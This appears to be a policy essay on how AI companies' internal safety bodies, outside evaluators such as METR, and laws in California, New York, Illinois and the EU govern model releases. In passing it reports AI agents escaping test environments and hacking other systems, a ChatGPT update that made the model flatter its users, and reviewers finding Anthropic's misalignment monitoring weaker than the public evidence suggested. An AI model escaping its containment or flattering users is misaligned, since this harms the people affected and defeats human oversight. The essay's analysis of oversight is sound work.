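| Power over a release | Recommends | Can halt it | Must approve relevant decisions jointly with the chief executive |
| Who appoints | The company's leadership | The OpenAI Foundation's board, most of whose members also direct the company | Anthropic's policy does not specify |
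| Who can remove | Leadership decides each year whether to reappoint members | The Foundation's board | The policy sets no term and no grounds for removal |
| Information | Staff reports on capabilities and safeguards | Papers that go to the company's directors, briefings on major releases and contact with safety staff | The draft Risk Report, colleagues' criticism of it and some reports of broken rules |
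| Resources | No separate budget in the framework | A right to reasonable staff and technical access, at the company's expense | Oversees resources for carrying out the policy, with no separate budget specified |

OpenAI's advisory group has detailed evidence, but its members' positions are insecure. The committee has more power but knows less about each model. Anthropic's officer has both power and technical knowledge, but his position is secure mainly because he is a co-founder. The written rules would give little protection to a successor who was not one.

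A simple calculation can help show which weakness matters most. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety body has a 50% chance of discovering that a model is dangerous, and that its members then have a 50% chance of daring to object. Suppose also that leaders follow two-thirds of objections, about as often as the US Food and Drug Administration withheld approval from drugs its advisers opposed. The body would stop about 17% of dangerous models.

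| Change to the safety body | Dangerous models stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| A binding veto | 25% |
| Better information, so it discovers 90% of dangers | 30% |
| Secure jobs, so members object to 90% of the dangers they find | 30% |
| Better information and secure jobs | 54% |
| Better information, secure jobs and a veto | 81% |

In this example, the veto on its own achieves less than either of the other changes, because the body rarely raises an objection that leaders reject. The veto adds 8 percentage points when the body is badly informed and insecure, but 27 points when it is well informed and secure.

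The order changes if leaders seldom listen. If they followed only a tenth of objections, better information and secure jobs together would stop about 8% of dangerous models, while a veto alone would stop 25%. The calculation assumes that a veto doesn't affect the other two chances. Achiam's argument implies that product teams might share less with someone who can stop a launch, but economists' models suggest that a body with more power would investigate harder.

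The cases support the first version of the calculation more than the second. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon and the ethics board at Johns Hopkins could both have stopped the work but didn't recognise the danger. Coast IRB had a veto and a financial reason not to use it. In India, the joint board's formal power hardly mattered, because Microsoft could run the test without the board. The main counterexample is Discovery's launch in 2006, when two well-informed officials in protected posts objected and the administrator overruled them. Only a veto could have changed that decision, though the shuttle came back safely.

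Tenure and information therefore seem to matter more than the veto for most companies, though the evidence comes from a handful of cases in very different fields. The best next step depends on what a body already has. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, so it would gain most from its own analysts and automatic notice of every planned launch. Anthropic's officer would gain most from a fixed term that only the Long-Term Benefit Trust could cut short. OpenAI's advisory group needs secure terms before anything else, because members whom the chief executive can replace each year would mostly approve the chief executive's decisions even if they had a veto.

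## Who answers for a release that is approved or blocked

The protections that let a safety officer refuse a launch also make the officer harder to hold to account. If a chief executive cannot dismiss the officer for an honest refusal, dismissing the officer for a foolish one will also be difficult.

Two invented cases help compare the designs. In the first, a company releases a model even though a member of its safety body had argued that the safeguards were too weak, and criminals use the model to shut down hospital computer systems. In the second, a company delays the release of a model by three months. The model would have helped hospitals fix the flaws criminals were exploiting, and later tests find nothing wrong with it.

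### The two cases under each design

If the safety body only advises, the chief executive answers for both outcomes, because only the chief executive could authorise the launch or hold back the useful model. But outsiders also need to know what the chief executive knew, because someone who rejected a clear warning about hospitals deserves far more blame than someone who never received one. Outsiders can't tell these two cases apart unless the company publishes the advice or a court obtains it.

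A veto makes the warning enforceable, but it also gives the chief executive an excuse. After the hospital attacks, the executive can say that the people who could have stopped the launch did not. That is a poor defence, because the executive still chose to launch, but the public may accept it. In the second case, the officer clearly made the decision to block the release but will seldom have to defend it, because the hospitals don't know the model exists and so cannot complain about its absence.

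When a harmful model is released under joint approval, the chief executive can claim to have relied on the officer's reading of the tests, and the officer can claim to have relied on the chief executive's view of the benefits. When a useful model is blocked, an outsider can't tell who refused. The chief executive can tell customers that the officer would not sign, while the officer tells colleagues that the chief executive would not pay for more tests.

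Giving the board power to reverse release decisions spreads responsibility further. Executives can say that the directors could have stepped in, and directors can say that nobody told them the safeguards were weak. A board committee that blocks a useful model acts as a group, and at OpenAI its proceedings are confidential.

Shareholders can sue directors, but under Delaware law, which governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm, they have the best chance of winning when a board made no serious attempt to oversee safety. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max killed 346 people, a Delaware judge let a lawsuit against the company's directors proceed in 2021 because shareholders had plausibly alleged that the board had no real system for monitoring aircraft safety. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. A board that held regular safety briefings and then made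 a bad decision would be much harder to sue. Directors therefore have a stronger legal reason to set up a safety committee than to make sure it decides well.

### Why an officer may refuse too much

An officer whom people blame for disasters but never for delays has a reason to block harmless models. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost $250 million, so it was worthwhile only if the chance of a $200 billion disaster exceeded 1 in 800. Suppose the officer would lose 10,000 points of career and reputation for approving a model that causes a disaster, but only one point, for awkwardness with colleagues, for a needless refusal. An officer who considered only these penalties would refuse any model with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster. If the true chance were 1 in 2,000, the officer would impose a $250 million delay to avoid $100 million of expected harm, wasting $150 million.

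The result reverses if the chief executive can dismiss the officer. If an officer who refused a release would probably lose the job, and with it 100 points, the officer would refuse only when the chance of disaster exceeded 1 in 100. The officer would then approve a model with a 1 in 200 chance of disaster, although its expected harm is $1 billion. A secure term could therefore turn an officer who is far too lenient into one who is far too strict. With these figures, the officer's limit would match the 1 in 800 standard only if the officer lost 12.5 points for a needless refusal.

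Real officers also care about doing the job well, so the effect should be smaller than this. It is still hard to correct, because no one can show that a blocked model would have been harmless. When an officer refuses a release, the board could instead check whether the officer named the danger, looked for a less restrictive safeguard and answered the product team's evidence on time. That would discourage lazy refusals without punishing careful ones that may have been mistaken.

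### When several people share the blame

Shared decisions can make people less careful. Suppose reading the evidence thoroughly takes a signatory 10 points of effort and lowers the chance of a disaster by 2 in 1,000. A signatory who would bear all 10,000 points of blame for a disaster reduces their expected blame by 20 points by doing the reading. If two signatories split the blame equally, each reduces it by 10 points, which only equals the effort, so neither has a clear reason to bother. If a chief executive and five directors split it equally, each reduces it by about three points, and a selfish member of the group would skim the file.

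The law can prevent people from dividing blame in this way by making each of them responsible for their own certification, whatever the others sign. The Facebook privacy order made Mark Zuckerberg and the compliance officers certify separately, and US securities law has required the same of a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer since 2002.

British bank regulators go further and make individual senior managers answerable for particular parts of a bank. In April 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to check that the main supplier was ready. The supplier's assurances and the board's approval of the move did not excuse him. But the fine came five years after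 the launch and was much smaller than the £48.65 million that regulators had fined the bank.

An AI company could make its safety officer and chief executive each fully responsible for a different part of the release decision. The safety officer would certify that the evidence was complete and state the remaining risk, and the chief executive would certify that the benefits justified it. The officer would answer for worthless tests, while the chief executive would answer for a reckless release if the tests were sound. However, personal liability may deter good candidates, and it would make the officer in the earlier calculation even more cautious.

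### Rules that make a veto easier to defend

A company worried that its safety officer would block too many releases could limit the veto to named risks, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and require the officer to tie each refusal to one of them. But the list will miss dangers that nobody expected, which is why the California memorandum lets OpenAI's committee halt a model that passes every threshold. The update that made ChatGPT flatter its users would probably not have fitted any of these three risks. The company could give the officer a full veto over the named risks and, for anything else, only the power to delay a launch for two weeks and refer it to the board.

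Deadlines also help, provided the company decides beforehand what happens if the safety body misses one. If the release is approved by default, product teams can overwhelm a small safety staff with a long file just before a holiday. A default refusal lets the safety body block a launch by doing nothing, and nobody has to defend the decision. A fairer rule would let the safety body extend the deadline once, with written reasons, after which the case would go to the directors automatically.

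An appeal to the board leaves the final decision to people who can be required to vote by name. It would protect a company from an unreasonable officer, and under European guidance, banks should already have an appeal process when a risk officer holds a veto. But a chief executive with a friendly board could win every appeal, and the veto would then only delay a release briefly. A yearly count of appeals and their results would reveal this fairly quickly.

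Requiring written reasons is probably the easiest remedy. A refusal should identify the danger, the evidence for it and what would change the officer's mind, while an approval should explain why the remaining objections were not enough to stop the launch. The main drawback is legal. If an executive dismissed a warning about hospitals in a memo, a victim's lawyer would ask for that memo first, so the company's own lawyers may advise people to write less, or to route the discussion through them in the hope of keeping it confidential.

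If a company published only its overrides, the executive would face criticism for rejecting advice but not for following bad advice. The executive might then give in to every objection, recreating the problem of the over-cautious officer. Publishing refusals as well would balance this by exposing the executive to criticism for following bad advice too.

A company could avoid most of the harm to its trade secrets by publishing totals once a year: how many launches the safety body reviewed, how many it opposed, how many of those went ahead and how many useful models it later cleared unchanged. It could publish individual cases after a few months, when rivals would learn less from them. Totals would reveal a chief executive who rejected most objections or an officer who objected to nearly everything, though they would not show whether any one decision was right.

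### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Directors and the public also need someone who can tell them whether the reasons are any good. METR, a non-profit, has reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports.

Anthropic published its second report in August 2026. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed an eleven-month gap it had previously missed in one of its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of the misalignment assessment, but this is not a substitute for an outside review.

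In October, METR responded with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to do such harm, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

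The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement. If a model is safe because it is weak, the reassurance no longer applies once the company builds a stronger one. Anthropic would need better evidence to reach the same conclusion about its next release, which readers can learn from the review but not from the word "low" alone.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, had earlier found a similar problem in the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Two executives had approved the argument, but its evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence, but it agreed because later tests showed that the model could not do the work.

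These reviews also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but readers had to rely on the company choosing not to use these powers.

Anthropic has since changed the terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it would give a METR team access similar to its employees', because it wanted to be "publicly accountable" for decisions whose evidence it could not fully publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can no longer veto findings but can require redactions in agreed categories, and that it decides what belongs in them. The categories include legally privileged material,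 according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

The first results, on 5 November, were mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers' work. That may be a good reason, since a safety review should not help rivals build more dangerous models faster, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

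The evaluators could still disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for such research, but it based this on models it expected to build.

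Some critics think the arrangement does more harm than good. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

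Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but those examiners work for an agency that can punish the bank. METR can only publish, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not require the company to respond to a review or delay a release because of it. The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic to be useful is less convincing, because twice in one year it has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It might have been even harsher if it had no relationship to protect.

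A reviewer that works with several companies can also compare them, and depends less on any one of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. The proposal would address part of Gyges' objection.

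Anthropic's policy also provides for a second kind of outside review, in which a third party checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. This reviewer doesn't judge whether the company's decisions were good. It could confirm that both executives had signed, but METR is better placed to assess whether signing was the right decision.

### What the law requires inside a company

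California's SB 53 lets a company choose whether an internal safety body advises on releases or can veto them. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes their internal governance controls, as the law firm ZwillGen explains, but the law does not require a safety board, a responsible officer or a veto. Only the company can be fined under the law.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) measured the law against ten principles, including accountability and governance, and found that it matched them only partly or vaguely. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable, describing a bargain in which companies design their own risk management, because they hold much of the expertise, and government bodies verify their claims.

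Fining companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write vague ones, because vague rules are harder to verify. Investigators can easily check whether a company got the two signatures it promised on every release, but they have almost no way to test whether its review was "appropriate."

Companies can also put their firmest promises in a different document. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework, which is separate from its compliance document, includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has two documents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. If a court treated only the compliance framework as enforceable by California, the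 state might be unable to fine Anthropic for ignoring the joint approval rule in its voluntary policy.

SB 53 does more for the independence of safety staff. Brookings lists whistleblower protections among the law's main requirements, and they cover employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, including most people on an internal safety body. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous channel for reporting dangers and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, which is too infrequent to stop most launches.

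The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have required companies to designate senior staff responsible for compliance and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments then brought the law much closer to California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

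An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could presumably discover that a company had skipped its own release procedure, though perhaps not until months after the launch.

The EU's code of practice comes closest to prescribing a responsible officer. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assign four jobs: overseeing the risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. The code describes one arrangement that counts as compliance, in which a board committee or other independent body oversees the risks and executives such as the head of research manage them. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work and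 must not also run research or product development.

An officer who is also chief scientist, as Jared Kaplan is at Anthropic, would not fit that last description. Anthropic, which has signed the code, could give the role to someone else or show that it meets the commitment in another way. The code doesn't give the risk executive a veto, but it requires the company to explain to the EU's AI Office why it is going ahead with a model and how it made the decision, so a regulator should at least learn who decided.

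| | Veto over releases | Named officer | Who pays for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | No | The company, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Apparently not | Not clearly, after the amendments | The company, up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Apparently not | Apparently not | Apparently the company |
| EU code and AI Act | No | Suggested, with separate roles | The company, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

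### Whether only an outsider can be both independent and accountable

Inside a company, the people who can punish an officer for a bad judgement can usually also punish the officer for an unwelcome one. A public regulator doesn't depend on the company for money or promotion, and it has to answer to courts and legislators. Supporters of outside control conclude that only a regulator can be both fully independent and fully accountable. Anthropic partly agrees. It writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate.

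The European Commission has had a power of this kind since 2 August 2026, when it became able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. A company's chief executive cannot override such an order, but the company can challenge it in court, where independent judges can examine the Commission's reasons. The Commission has not yet shown how readily it will use the power. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after AI agents from both companies had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

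The US government acted sooner and with less legal basis. An executive order in June set up a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to top models, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

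The Commerce Department's veto was independent in that nobody at Anthropic could have overruled it, but it was much less accountable. According to The Information, the administration was still refusing in early November to release information on the testing framework, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the government applies a consistent standard. Governments also have their own interests. Anthropic had clashed with the Department of War, and a company in that position may suspect that a safety order has another purpose, even when it doesn't.

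Requiring the government to prove its case in court before blocking a release would make it more accountable but slower to act. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, objected that this bar was enormously high. Evidence about a new model is often inconclusive, and by the time a danger is plainly imminent, the model may already be in use. Instead, the government could order a release blocked and a court could review the order soon afterward, with the release on hold while judges consider the government's reasons.

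Opponents of relying on outsiders reply that outsiders know less than the company and find things out later. METR's October review supports them. METR published it about two months after the risk report, which described the models of mid-July. Even with employee-like access, the evaluators could not show the public most of their best evidence. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, adds that reviewers need expertise suited to each system. An evaluator who tests only the model can also miss what it can do when other software lets it act as an agent.

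Acting late does harm in both of the hospital cases. Withdrawing the harmful model after the attacks cannot undo them, and a regulator that holds up the useful one may not understand what hospitals are losing. The Commerce Department's order in June took away models that Anthropic's customers were already using. An internal officer could have raised a concern during training, when a change of plan would have disrupted far fewer people.

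More staff and earlier access would narrow this gap, but a regulator would still depend on the company to tell it where to look. Britain's nuclear rules deal with this by making operators report the safety advice they reject. If AI companies had to do the same before a launch, a regulator with the power to block launches could concentrate on the few that the companies' own experts had opposed. It would still miss any danger those experts had overlooked or been afraid to mention.
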